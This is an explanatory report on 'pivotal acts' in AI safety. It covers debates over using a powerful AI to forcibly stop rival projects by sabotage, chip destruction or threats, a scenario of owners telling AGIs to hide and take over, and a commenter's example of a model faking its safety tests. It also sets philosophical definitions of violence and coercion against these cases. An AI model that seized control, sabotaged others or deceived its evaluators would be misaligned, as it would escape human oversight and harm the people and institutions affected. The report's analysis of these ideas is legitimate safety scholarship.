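# Pivotal acts in AI safety: whether stopping rival AI projects by force is violence, and what it would take to be safe

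## What is a pivotal act?

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI. The term is commonly used more narrowly to mean that the first group to build a powerful AI it can control uses that AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an introductory entry on the educational site AISafety.info, gives the example of an AI that systematically destroys the computing hardware needed for further AI development.

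The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Proponents of the idea wanted to give researchers enough time to work out how to make AI safe in general. They hoped that an AI fit for one limited job would be easier to get right than one that people could trust with everything.

A few other terms come up often. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. AISafety.info contrasts it with programs that are good at one narrow thing, such as board games or driving. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers intend, including in situations they did not foresee, and "the alignment problem" is how to do that.

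A group has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that it could impose its will on everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no rival able to resist it. A group can have a decisive strategic advantage without becoming a singleton. A company whose AI could disable every rival project would have the advantage, at least for a while, but it would become a singleton only if it used its lead to take charge and then stayed in charge. People who hear "pivotal act" as a polite name for world takeover tend to assume that a group with such an advantage would go on to become a singleton.

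These are working definitions. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the field still lacks clarity about many of its key terms. The meaning of "pivotal act" has been especially unsettled.

### The definition on Arbital

Yudkowsky described the idea in 2015 on Arbital, his reference site. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The horizon is so long because the effects of most good and bad events fade over a billion years. After that long, the main difference left is whether humanity, or anything it would value, survived. The opposite of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference on the same scale. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts everything it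 can reach into them.

Yudkowsky also labelled "pivotal act" a "guarded term", meaning one that people should refuse to stretch, because he expected them to want to. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction starts offering grants for "AI safety". A researcher can be much more confident of finishing a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment than one on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. So the researcher writes about trucks and argues that the work is relevant because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but Yudkowsky objects that a non-zero effect on the largest stakes differs from a game-changing one, and that if arguments like this count, funders will end up paying for ordinary research that universities would have done anyway.

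The sign of a strained case, on his account, is a step where the proposed act feeds a large common pool that many other things also feed. One of his examples is an AI so tightly confined that it can only report whether certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs. Such a machine would help mathematics, and mathematics helps alignment research, but so do a great many other things, and the danger from everyone else's AI would be just where it was before. (He allows that somebody may yet think of a brilliant use for it, in which case MIRI would change its mind.)

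Curing cancer does not count as a pivotal act, for much the same reason. Yudkowsky lists it as not "astronomically significant", along with proving the Riemann Hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market. He says a cure would be good for you but would not resolve the alignment problem.

By comparison, Yudkowsky imagines a limited AI that, when instructed, builds a scanner for uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Its operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of research takes less than four days. The uploads might still fail to solve alignment, but they would work far faster than everyone else and have practically unlimited time to check their work. The AI would also have produced the only uploads in the world, rather than adding to a common pool. The example depends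 on technology that nobody has, which is part of why it needs a powerful AI.

To tie this together Yudkowsky compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards. The deck holds many ordinary cards and a few aces. The aces are superintelligences, red for the kind that turns out well and black for the kind that turns out badly, and the dealing goes on until an ace comes up or some other card stops it. A chess program is an ordinary card, and so is a voice assistant. It may arrive first, and it may be all that consumers want, but the next card is still coming. Here is how he sorts the special cards:

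- A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal.
- A card that makes the dealing 1% slower or faster is not.
- A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal".
- A joker that permanently keeps any ace from turning up is astronomically significant, though not necessarily good.

The third verdict excludes a lot of admirable work from the definition. With about eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would save about eighty million lives in expectation. A permanent worldwide halt to AI would be the joker. Calling such a halt significant doesn't settle whether anyone should want it.

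### How the meaning moved

At first, "pivotal" covered disasters as well. The older version of the page used the word for events that decisively settle a win or a loss, and listed an unaligned AI taking over the universe alongside the enhancement of human intelligence. This confused conversations, because someone who asks how hard pivotal acts tend to be usually wants to know about saving the world, and destroying it looks much easier.

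In mid-November 2021, a contributor to the online discussion edited the page with Yudkowsky's approval so that "pivotal act" now means only the good kind. The edit used "existential catastrophe" for the bad kind and "astronomically significant event" for both. The timing mattered because MIRI was then publishing a series of long conversations about its views. The *Pivotal Acts* index on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, lists Yudkowsky's exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo under 15 November 2021.

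Those conversations carried the phrase to a much wider audience. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the same forum, Raemon (2022) recalls first hearing the term in 2020 and seeing it spread quickly after the MIRI series. Raemon suspects that most people picked it up from context and never read the definition. One reader of the definition objected to its description of what "AI alignment researchers" had found they needed, and guessed that this meant about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office.

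People who picked up the term from context mostly took it to mean stopping rivals. According to the AISafety.info entry, it typically refers to a unilateral action that uses powerful AI to significantly delay AI progress or limit who can build dangerous systems. When a commenter challenged a LessWrong writer for using the term this way, the writer answered that the usage was already very well established, which seems right. Johannes C. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people go further and mistake the concept for a dystopian plan to "deploy AGI to take over the world". He restates the wider sense, an act that takes humanity out of the danger zone and into a position from which it can flourish. In study notes also titled *Pivotal act*, one reader asks whether the point is to form a singleton or to prevent others from forming one, and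 whether destroying the world counts.

There is even some doubt about whether a pivotal act has to involve AI. According to the AISafety.info entry, Yudkowsky has stressed that he meant an act that uses powerful AI. Perhaps he has, but Arbital's own list of potential pivotal acts fits that poorly. Its first item is human intelligence enhancement strong enough that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest people now, with no AI mentioned. The list then turns to things that a limited "Task AGI" might do, meaning an AI that carries out a restricted job on instruction:

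- upload humans and run them at speeds closer to an AI's own;
- prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences;
- design or deploy nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to one of the other items.

So a pivotal act need not be forcible. Enhancing human intelligence takes nothing from a rival laboratory, and neither does running uploaded researchers at high speed. However, whoever controlled fifty experts thinking 10,000 times faster than everyone else would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, even without wanting one. Only the item about hostile superintelligences directly involves stopping other people, and Yudkowsky adds that in the nice case the prevention is temporary and the collateral damage acceptable. He rates a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies, probably the closest thing on the page to a lawful worldwide halt,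 as only "borderline".

Raemon also complained that people were stretching "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Under the definition, a delay is not enough on its own. In the discussion below the post, a defender of the concept said that a six-year delay would be enough if a second plan would secure humanity's future provided that everyone survived the first six years after AGI arrives. Without a second plan, the delay would have to last until alignment is solved. Another commenter's favourite version was to delay AGI for ten years and use the time to work on alignment. The defender was wary of fixed periods like this because they depend on promising to do something very novel by a deadline. Someone replied to the defender that the people who call plain delay a pivotal act do not pair it with a second plan, and that they had seemed surprised, in conversation,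 to learn that they needed one.

By the original standard, an attack that destroyed every rival project would not be a pivotal act if it left the attackers with no idea what to do next. This conflicts with using the phrase as shorthand for eliminating competitors.

People mostly argue about forcible pivotal acts, which stop other AI projects without their consent, by sabotage, destruction or threat. The rest of this report is about these acts.

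### Is the concept any use?

One commenter on Raemon's post thought that people would reason better about AI risk if they dropped the term "pivotal act" altogether. He argued that it introduces an artificial break into a continuous range of actions and encourages people to imagine heroic deeds, when "Heroic changes are mostly not the way you improve safety of complex systems." He also argued that it replaces a messy, ambiguous problem with a crisp one that may be harder. He challenged readers to name any pivotal act in the past three billion years.

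He compared making AI safe to making a nuclear power plant safe, which engineers do by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that one failure does not lead to another. He granted that heroics can matter, and that armed police storming the control room in time would have prevented the Chernobyl disaster. But most nuclear safety does not come from heroics, and he expected the same of AI. He preferred to look for forces that push steadily in a good direction, such as profit, professional culture or the usefulness of alignment techniques to companies that want products that work, though he did not claim that these would be enough.

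The deck of cards example has the problem he describes. Moving the red aces from 10% to 90% counts as pivotal while moving the odds from 50% to 51% does not, but Yudkowsky gives no threshold between them. Eighty separate one-point improvements would also add up to the same change as the single dramatic card, though that many may not be available.

The concept's defender argued that AGI will destroy the world by default, and that reaching a good future requires some deliberate, major event along the way. He thought the rarity of heroes in history is little evidence about an invention with no precedent, and that treating AGI as just another "complex system" ignores nearly everything known about this particular case. He also thought vagueness makes things look more hopeful than they should, because people who never commit to a concrete sequence of events never have to face the trade-offs in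 their plans.

Much of this rests on the claim that catastrophe is the default, but accepting that claim does not settle the argument. The critic was willing to read it as meaning that the present course ends in disaster if it continues, but he thought the change of course could come gradually, through pressures that nobody would recognise as historic at the time. Andrew Critch makes a related proposal in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, in which many institutions bring about the change through separate acts.

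The two sides disagreed less about vocabulary than it seemed. Raemon argued that people who dislike the idea of pivotal acts are free not to use it, but should not water down the term. Many plans that sound helpful would not get humanity out of danger even if someone carried out all of them at once. Without a term reserved for actions that would, almost any work can pass as relevant. The critic agreed that it is worth asking what safe outcome any plan is supposed to reach, but he objected to an assumption he saw behind the term, that many small changes generally don't add up. A strict definition doesn't show that this assumption is true. Anyone who thinks survival depends on a pivotal act, especially a forcible one, has to argue for that separately.

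## Why would anyone think rival AI projects must be stopped by force?

Anyone who defends forcible pivotal acts needs a reason why the first group to build AGI can't just use it carefully and leave everyone else alone. The best-known attempt to give one is in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster that Yudkowsky posted in June 2022. Points 4 to 6 of the list carry most of the argument, and one step of it is clearer in his conversation with Richard Ngo from the year before. It goes roughly like this:

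1. The ability to build AGI spreads. The chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. Two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five others could too.
2. One careless group is enough. An AGI that its makers failed to align would kill everyone, however careful the other groups were with theirs.
3. The leader can't fix this by holding back, or by building something too weak to be dangerous, because someone else will build the dangerous version a little later.
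4. Nothing that people can do without a powerful AI would stop the others.
5. So while only one group or a few have AGI, somebody has to use it to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one.

The argument for force depends heavily on a deadline. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky guessed that, at best, only a very few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years. He thought an agreement among the big companies to hold off would only postpone the problem, because smaller and smaller groups would become able to build AGI. To remove the deadline, the whole world would have to halt progress in both hardware and software.

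He is scornful about weak but safe systems. If all you want is an object that does nothing dangerous, he says, you could use a sponge, but building a sponge doesn't stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. (He picked on Facebook because he thought the people running its lab openly disdained talk of AGI safety.)

Although force is not among the premises, the argument leads to it because the other groups don't want to stop. Yudkowsky told Ngo that every act strong enough to work lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people in politics treat as respectable. He also claims that any AI able to carry out such an act would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

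### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a strong enough act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips companies use to train and run most large AI models. In the 2021 conversation he said "melt" instead of "burn", and imagined tiny self-replicating machines that would melt GPUs and do nothing else.

Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate destroying the world's GPUs. An AI that had to hunt down every GPU in the open world would need to get a huge number of details right, which would make it needlessly hard to align. He told Ngo he had a different act in mind that would be easier to align but just as far outside the Overton window, and he didn't say what it was.

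The example of burning all GPUs indicates roughly how powerful the AI would have to be and how outrageous people would find the plan. Yudkowsky calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed. He chose an overestimate so that when someone says "how dare you", he can reply that he isn't planning to do that. He couldn't say this if burning all GPUs were exactly the least that would work, because then it would be the right answer.

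He also uses it to test other people's ideas. When someone proposes a clever way to align an AI, he asks how they would use it to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Often the system turns out to be unable to do anything so powerful, or able to but no longer easy to align.

Yudkowsky's disclaimer applies only to this particular act. He still thinks somebody has to do something about as drastic.

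### What if the AIs do as they are told?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on someone building an AI that its makers can't control. Seth Herd thinks disaster is likely even if no one does (*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, 2024).

Herd supposes that researchers solve alignment and that the resulting AGI follows its owner's orders. He expects AGI to be built this way because people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average, and because an AI that follows instructions looks easier to build than one with good values of its own. He also expects progress to be fairly slow, in which case the first AGI couldn't do anything as spectacular as melting the world's chips. Its owners would have to sabotage their rivals by more ordinary means and then monitor everyone. That could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the owners may not have the nerve to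 try it.

If nobody stops rival projects, AGI spreads to more and more owners, and sooner or later one of them tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, they all end up worse off than if nobody had. People who play it repeatedly can learn to cooperate, because cheaters can expect punishment in later rounds. In Herd's version they play only once, since the first to attack probably wins for good, and the number of players keeps growing. The closest precedent is the nuclear standoff, which humanity has survived so far, but it has only nine participants.

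He is especially worried that someone with selfish plans for the future would move first, because such a person would hesitate much less than decent people to order something that risks mass destruction.

A commenter objected that Herd's premises conflict. If the first attack wins, the attack is itself the pivotal act, so it can't have been that difficult. If a pivotal act is too hard, even a successful attacker can't keep others from building new AIs and displacing it. Herd conceded that the same capabilities serve for an attack and a pivotal act, but replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody, so well-meaning owners put it off until it would be even bloodier or until the worst owner acts instead. I think this makes the scenario consistent, but it weakens his original claim that the first groups probably won't act. Herd seems to have noticed, because two days after posting he added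 that they probably will attempt a pivotal act before AGI spreads, even if it is risky.

The argument also depends on what fighting with AGIs would be like. Eli Tyre, whose similar argument Herd cites, says a pre-emptive act is needed only if two conditions hold. The first is that attack beats defence, or that the smarter side wins regardless. The second is that the winning technology is cheap or easy to develop in secret. Tyre finds both conditions reasonable, but they are guesses about weapons that nobody has built.

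Herd hopes for a collective pivotal act rather than a takeover by one company. If there are only a few AGIs, and their owners have similar values, the owners could declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely so that other governments would accept it, and use their AGIs to enforce it with as little force as possible. He asked readers to help him judge how likely people are to cooperate like this. The moratorium would still be forced on anyone who hadn't agreed to it.

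### Does the conclusion follow?

Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), posted two months before Yudkowsky's list, replied to a version of the argument that Critch had heard from dozens of people. Some were joking, but at least a dozen meant it. When he pressed them, they told him that AGI labs should of course shut down other AGI labs by force, because otherwise it wouldn't get done.

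Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction. He also accepts that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI, though he would say that the world allows this, not the leading group. But he doesn't think it follows that the leading group should destroy its rivals' hardware. A group with AGI doesn't have to use it directly on its rivals. It will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can show them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation. Critch denies only that one company has to do all the work and make all the judgements, and isn't proposing to leave everything to governments.

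The first commenter under the post, whom Critch calls John, thought this was too hopeful. John pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The world still hadn't banned it, he said, despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. He argued that AI should be harder to regulate because its worst problems, unlike a plague, are difficult to notice, and because there is far more money in it. Yudkowsky made the same point as a dare: "Go get gain-of-function banned, even, that should be vastly simpler." Critch replied that he might take Yudkowsky's side of that bet if he were watching from outside the universe, but that giving up on institutions wasn't productive.

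The dare now has a partial answer. On 28 July 2026, the US government adopted a policy that bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). CITI Program, which provides compliance training for researchers, points out that the policy does not ban all privately funded work, and that stopping all of it would take further legislation. The policy took four years and covers only one country's public money. That is more than John expected of institutions, but companies pay for most frontier AI, so a similar ban on federal support would affect almost none of it.

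John had already conceded, about a year after the original exchange, that he should lose some credit for the comment, though perhaps not much, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work. Another commenter suggested that governments might respond better to AI than to gain-of-function research, which threatens individuals much more than it threatens governments. The commenter argued that a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would frighten the people who make the rules.

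John's more basic complaint was that Critch listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing it to the alternative. Critch answered that John was ignoring the damage a group does beforehand by intending and preparing for such an act. John said he saw the argument but still thought, without giving a calculation, that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude" (at least a hundredfold), even allowing for other people's reactions.

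A third commenter raised another problem with John's estimate. If a company melted every GPU, every government would become its enemy and could rebuild the factories. To prevent that, the company would need an AI that could defeat all the world's armies, and it would then have to become the government or win the existing ones over. The commenter didn't think that was obviously easier than persuading governments in the first place. John agreed that melting GPUs wouldn't count as a pivotal act without some way to prevent new ones from being made. But he said that an act needn't anger governments, and suggested AI-driven propaganda as one possibility, though propaganda is itself a form of persuasion.

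One reader of the EA Forum copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected that people who favour pivotal acts are just much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and getting global institutions to act on it, and aren't committing a fallacy. I think that's right. The argument becomes valid with the added premise that lawful persuasion will fail, and most of its defenders believe that premise. Another reader there said that someone with unlimited technical ability wouldn't need any political ability, and vice versa, but that any realistic plan needs some of each, and needs more of one when it has less of the other.

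### How sure do you have to be?

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, responds at length to *AGI Ruin*, which came out the same month. He says that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a hard policy problem that requires a kind of international coordination that has often failed when the stakes were clearer. In 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence.

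He still thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. Aligned AI could help in many smaller ways, such as speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the danger convincingly. It could also use up the "free energy" (roughly, the easy opportunities for gaining money and power that nobody has taken yet) that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Enough of this could greatly reduce the risk without any single step being decisive.

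This works only if there is time for the steps. Christiano himself expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years rather than decades, and he sees a real chance that it will take only months. That would leave little time for a research programme and even less for a treaty.

Christiano's other objection is that Yudkowsky is too confident about policy. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a lab gains enough power to dictate to the whole world, then uses it for a fairly limited policy such as restricting powerful computers. But building an AI that strong carries an enormous risk of killing everyone. Christiano says you'd have to be extremely confident about the details of the policy situation to prefer that route to ordinary political influence. Someone who knew a lot more about government than he does might be entitled to such confidence, but he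 doesn't think Yudkowsky is. He says a worldwide restriction would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still gives it better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival.

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had similar doubts. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the views of eight members of its alignment team. The need for a pivotal act was among the points they disagreed with most. They accepted that something has to end the period of acute danger, but not that it must be a single move by a few people. They split over whether narrow AI would be enough and whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI. One expected most of the world to support not building such an AGI, and one thought that cooperation among Western labs alone might buy time. Eight people at one company are a small sample, and their employer runs one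 of the rival projects.

### An invented example

These numbers are made up to illustrate the choice. Suppose that five projects are running, and that each has a 3% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. Over ten years, that adds up to fifty project-years, so the chance of survival is 0.97^50, or about 22%.

Suppose that one project could carry out a forcible act straight away. The act has a 40% chance of ending the risk for good, a 40% chance of causing the catastrophe itself, and a 20% chance of changing nothing. The chance of survival is then 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.22, or about 44%, which is about twice the 22% chance if the project does nothing.

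Alternatively, suppose governments adopt a policy that halves each project's yearly risk to 1.5%. That gives 0.985^50, or about 47%, slightly better than the act. The table also includes a policy that might fail and a longer period.

| Choice | Survival over 10 years | Survival over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 5% |
| Forcible act | 44% | 41% |
| Policy that certainly halves the risk | 47% | 22% |
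| Policy with a 50% chance of halving the risk, otherwise no effect | 34% | 13% |

With these numbers, a policy that has at most a 50% chance of halving the risk is worse than the act. You would have to be about 90% sure that the policy would halve the risk before it matched the act. This is awkward for Christiano, because in this case the people who prefer policy are the ones who need to be confident.

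But 40% is optimistic. Yudkowsky thinks the first attempt to align a powerful AI will very probably fail. If the act has a 10% chance of success and a 70% chance of catastrophe, the chance of survival falls to about 14%, which is worse than doing nothing. Someone very pessimistic about alignment therefore has trouble using this argument, because the AI that stops the others has to work the first time.

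The case for force is stronger over the longer period, because a successful act ends the risk, while the policy only halves it. The policy looks good over ten years only if something else, such as a solution to alignment or a stricter policy, becomes available by the end of that time.

The example also leaves out that policy work can begin now, while the act has to wait for an AGI. Somebody could therefore try policy first and keep the act in reserve. Critch would say that openly keeping it in reserve makes the policy less likely to work.

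### The premises in 2026

The claim that capability spreads has held up reasonably well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models near the frontier, other American companies are trying to catch up, and several Chinese companies release strong models that anyone can download, though these still trail the best closed ones. Yudkowsky's prediction that five more groups would catch up within two years hasn't been tested, because the two years start when somebody has an AI that could destroy the world.

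At the same time, developing frontier models has become very expensive. One LessWrong writer who reviewed all of *AGI Ruin* (2022) in 2026 still agreed with most of it, but thought its claim that the world cannot refrain from building AGI was probably wrong. Training a frontier model takes far more computing than it did in 2022, and the supply chain behind it depends on hundreds of thousands of people. The writer argued that governments that were serious could hold up development for more than two years, even if algorithms kept improving, and cited as evidence a recent book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. MIRI now campaigns for a treaty to stop AI development, which would be odd if its leaders thought policy had no chance, though the writer allowed that Yudkowsky may just be acting out of desperation.

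A commenter thought this misread Yudkowsky's point. Yudkowsky had said that restraint by powerful actors only delays the danger, because somebody in a small country with enough chips will eventually build dangerous AI. On that reading, a treaty would help a great deal but wouldn't last forever.

The writer also disliked the idea that the leader must do something on the scale of burning all GPUs. It leads people to overestimate how powerful an AI must be to help, when a weaker one could demonstrate the danger to legislators or assist with alignment research. Overall, the writer found that four years of progress had fit Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's. AI had improved gradually, and companies had trained it on many short tasks and used it alongside people, much as Christiano predicted.

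Several commenters disagreed. One said that the gap between the two men's records wasn't so large, and reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Others argued over whether AI was any good at the research that matters for safety. One side said that companies train AI for profitable work that is easy to check, so it is much better at software than at the conceptual problems of alignment. The other side pointed to recent results in automated safety research.

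Another commenter explained how AI could suddenly become dangerous even if it improves gradually. Suppose that an AI's capability is 50 units below the level at which it becomes dangerous, and rises by one unit every month. For four years, each new model passes its safety tests, and the results are correct. A couple of months later, a new model can fake them, though it improved by no more than the others did. Anyone relying on small steps would need to have taken enough of them by then, but couldn't have learned from the test results that time was running out.

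## Is stopping an AI project by force violence?

Critch says that a project could shut down its rivals forcibly "even if nonviolently", so he treats force and violence as different things. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he defines forcible methods as ones that "violate or threaten to violate private property or public communication norms", and he lists four kinds:

- cyber sabotage, which means breaking into competitors' computers and destroying their data;
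- physical sabotage, which means destroying the hardware that AI depends on without directly harming any humans;
- social sabotage, which means using AI to mass-produce media campaigns that lead to a competitor's legal closure;
- threats, which means showing that you could do serious damage and then bargaining with competitors to shut down "or else".

None of these has to hurt anybody directly. Critch puts "directly" in brackets, but the word matters because other people may depend on the hardware and be hurt indirectly.

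Whether people call the act violent affects how they judge it. Ristroph (2011), in *Criminal Law in the Shadow of Violence*, argues that "violence" triggers strong intuitions about physical harm although its meaning is easy to stretch, and that fearful people therefore accept policies against "violent crime" with too little scrutiny. Similarly, calling the melting of a rival AI project's chips "nonviolent" could make it sound harmless, while calling it "violent" could end the discussion before anyone asks what the chips were for.

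### Four definitions

In the encyclopedia entry *Violence*, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady (1998) wants a definition that leaves open whether violence is ever permissible, because he thinks it is better to face that question directly than to settle it by definition. He begins with obvious examples, such as knife attacks, bombings and torture, and builds on the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines violence as physical force used so as to injure or damage persons or property. He adds psychological force, but only when the pressure is immediate and overwhelms the victim, as when a parent humiliates a child to the point of collapse.

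Definitions like this start from what the attacker does, while others start from what the victim suffers. *Two Concepts of Violence* (Bufacchi, 2005) describes the field as split between defining violence as destructive force and defining it as a violation of rights. Bufacchi himself proposes that violence violates someone's integrity, in the sense of wholeness. The definition in his 2007 book, quoted in Joan Tronto's review *Violence and social justice* (Tronto, 2010), covers the integrity of a "subject or object". The violation need not be intentional as long as it was foreseeable, and failing to act can also count.

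Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, defines violence much more broadly. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), he says violence is present when something keeps people's actual physical and mental condition below what it could have been. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century probably wasn't violence, because nobody could have prevented it, but a death from it today is, because the medicine exists. Galtung calls violence without an attacker structural violence, and he considers threats and lies to be psychological violence.

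Coady thinks this broad use of "violence" is confusing, because people don't normally apply the word to unfair taxes or discriminatory housing policies. He also thinks it encourages a belief that all social evils have one solution, when gun control might reduce shootings without reducing poverty. Bufacchi has a similar complaint and would rather call exploitation "exploitation" than "violence". *Structural Violence*, a reply to Coady's later book, defends Galtung, arguing that a careful reading of his work undercuts all of Coady's criticisms.

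The World Health Organization's definition is the most practical of the four. It covers the intentional use of physical force or power, "threatened or actual", against oneself, another person, a group or a community. The act must cause, or be likely to cause, injury, death, psychological harm, maldevelopment or deprivation. INEE's *Violence*, a glossary entry for people working on education in emergencies, uses the same wording. The definition mentions people and groups but not property.

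### Does breaking things count?

Whether a pivotal act that destroys only hardware is violence depends largely on whether violence includes damage to property. Coady's definition includes it. The political theorist Norman Geras used the word "violence" only for physical force that kills, injures or hurts human beings, which would exclude damage to property.

Under Galtung's full definition, destroying things isn't violence, though he allows that it might be a "degenerate" form. He thinks it can be psychological violence if people take it as a warning that they will be next, or if they lose something very dear to them. Critch predicts the first reaction. He says people at other companies would fear for their physical safety, because a raid on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them.

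Ordinary speakers call it violence when protesters smash up private property. Campbell, in *Some Reflections on Violence*, thinks this usage can mislead because it hides the difference between damage people suffer against their legitimate wishes, damage they welcome, and damage to which the idea of consent doesn't apply. The distinction doesn't much help someone who destroys a rival company's chips, since the company owns them and would object to losing them.

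However, a rival might secretly be glad to be stopped. Suppose a company wants everyone to stop but keeps going because its competitors do. If somebody disabled everyone's chips at once, the company would get what it wanted without having agreed to it. *Three questions about violence* (Bufacchi, 2022) distinguishes "unwanted" from "unconsented" violence, and for this company the act would be unconsented but not unwanted. For Coady, even consent wouldn't make the act nonviolent, since boxers agree to fight and still try to injure each other.

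Finlay (2017), in *The Concept of Violence in International Theory*, defines violence by two intentions. The attacker means to inflict destructive harm and chooses a technique that will stop the target from escaping or defending itself. Violence need not be noisy or sudden. Most people would call slow poisoning violence, an example Finlay takes from the philosopher John Harris. If losing valuable property is a harm, then using an AI to silently disable every competitor before any of them can respond is violence under this definition. The overwhelming superiority that would prevent a bloody fight is part of what makes the act violent, because it leaves competitors unable to defend themselves.

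### Threats, offers and coercion

Coercion means getting someone to do or stop doing something by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* distinguishes threats from offers by comparing what will happen to people if they refuse with what would have happened in the normal course of events. If refusing leaves them worse off, the proposal is a threat. If refusing changes nothing for them and accepting makes them better off, it is an offer. "Close your lab and we will share our profits with you" is an offer, and "close your lab or we will wipe your servers" is a threat.

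It is hard to decide what the normal course of events is. Nozick imagines an owner who beats a slave every day and then proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This looks like an offer compared with what usually happens, but it is a threat compared with what the owner morally ought to do, which is not to beat anyone. Nozick tentatively suggests using whichever comparison the recipient would prefer, so he treats the proposal as a threat.

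A defender of pivotal acts could say that nobody has a right to build an AI that might kill everyone, so a company forced to stop loses nothing it was entitled to. On Nozick's suggestion, this doesn't turn the threat into an offer, because the company would rather be left alone. The threat might still be justified, like the ones police officers make all the time.

Coercion and violence can also occur separately. A secret attack that destroys a competitor's chips is violent, but it doesn't coerce anyone because it leaves nobody a decision to make. A court can coerce a company into closing without anyone using violence.

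### Six cases

None of these philosophers was writing about AI companies, so the table shows how their definitions seem to apply. In the WHO column, "if people suffer" means that one of the listed harms to people must happen or be likely.

| Case | Forcible (Critch) | Coady | Bufacchi | Galtung | WHO | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a rival's data | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Marginal | If people suffer | No |
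| Disabling chips, nobody touched | Yes | Yes | Probably | Marginal | If people suffer | No |
| Threatening either | Yes | Rarely | Probably | Yes | If people suffer | Yes |
| A deceptive media campaign | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes | If people suffer | No |
| Buying up the chips or outcompeting everyone | No | No | Rarely | Often | Possibly | Usually not |
| Seizure under a court order | No | If officers injure or damage | If officers injure or damage | Possibly | If people suffer | Yes |

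It is unclear whether erasing data is violence under Coady's definition, which requires force, because deleting files takes almost no physical force. That seems a weak reason to treat erasing data differently from disabling chips, because a company can buy new chips but may have no way to recover a trained model or years of experiments. Under Bufacchi's definition, the answer depends on whether the attacker has broken something that was whole, however little effort it took.

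The definitions split differently over threats. Bufacchi told Sardoč in a 2019 Slovene interview, *Nasilje in družbena (ne)pravičnost*, that a narrow view of violence misses psychological violence such as threats, and that the definition should start from the victim's side. Coady counts a threat as violence only if the threat itself has an overwhelming effect, which a letter to a company's lawyers probably wouldn't have. The WHO definition explicitly includes threats, but a threat to delete files would still have to be likely to harm people to count.

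Galtung counts deception as violence even if nobody believes the lie, which hardly anyone else would do. Critch counts media campaigns as forcible under the part of his definition that covers communication norms. His example doesn't mention lying, but an honest campaign that persuaded legislators to close a company would be ordinary politics.

The definitions differ most on buying up the chip supply. A company that bought every advanced chip could stop its competitors as completely as one that melted the chips. Critch wouldn't call the purchase forcible, since the sellers agreed, and Coady wouldn't call it violent. Finlay's account also excludes most purchases, because he limits violence to destructive harm, as opposed to "appropriative" harm, in which someone gains by taking from others. Galtung says violence is present in a system when one group monopolises resources and other people end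 up below their potential, so he could call the purchase violent if, for example, medical researchers could no longer get computers. Under Nozick's test, the answer depends on what the buyer tells its competitors. "Sell us your company or we will cut off your chips" is a threat if they could otherwise have expected to go on buying chips.

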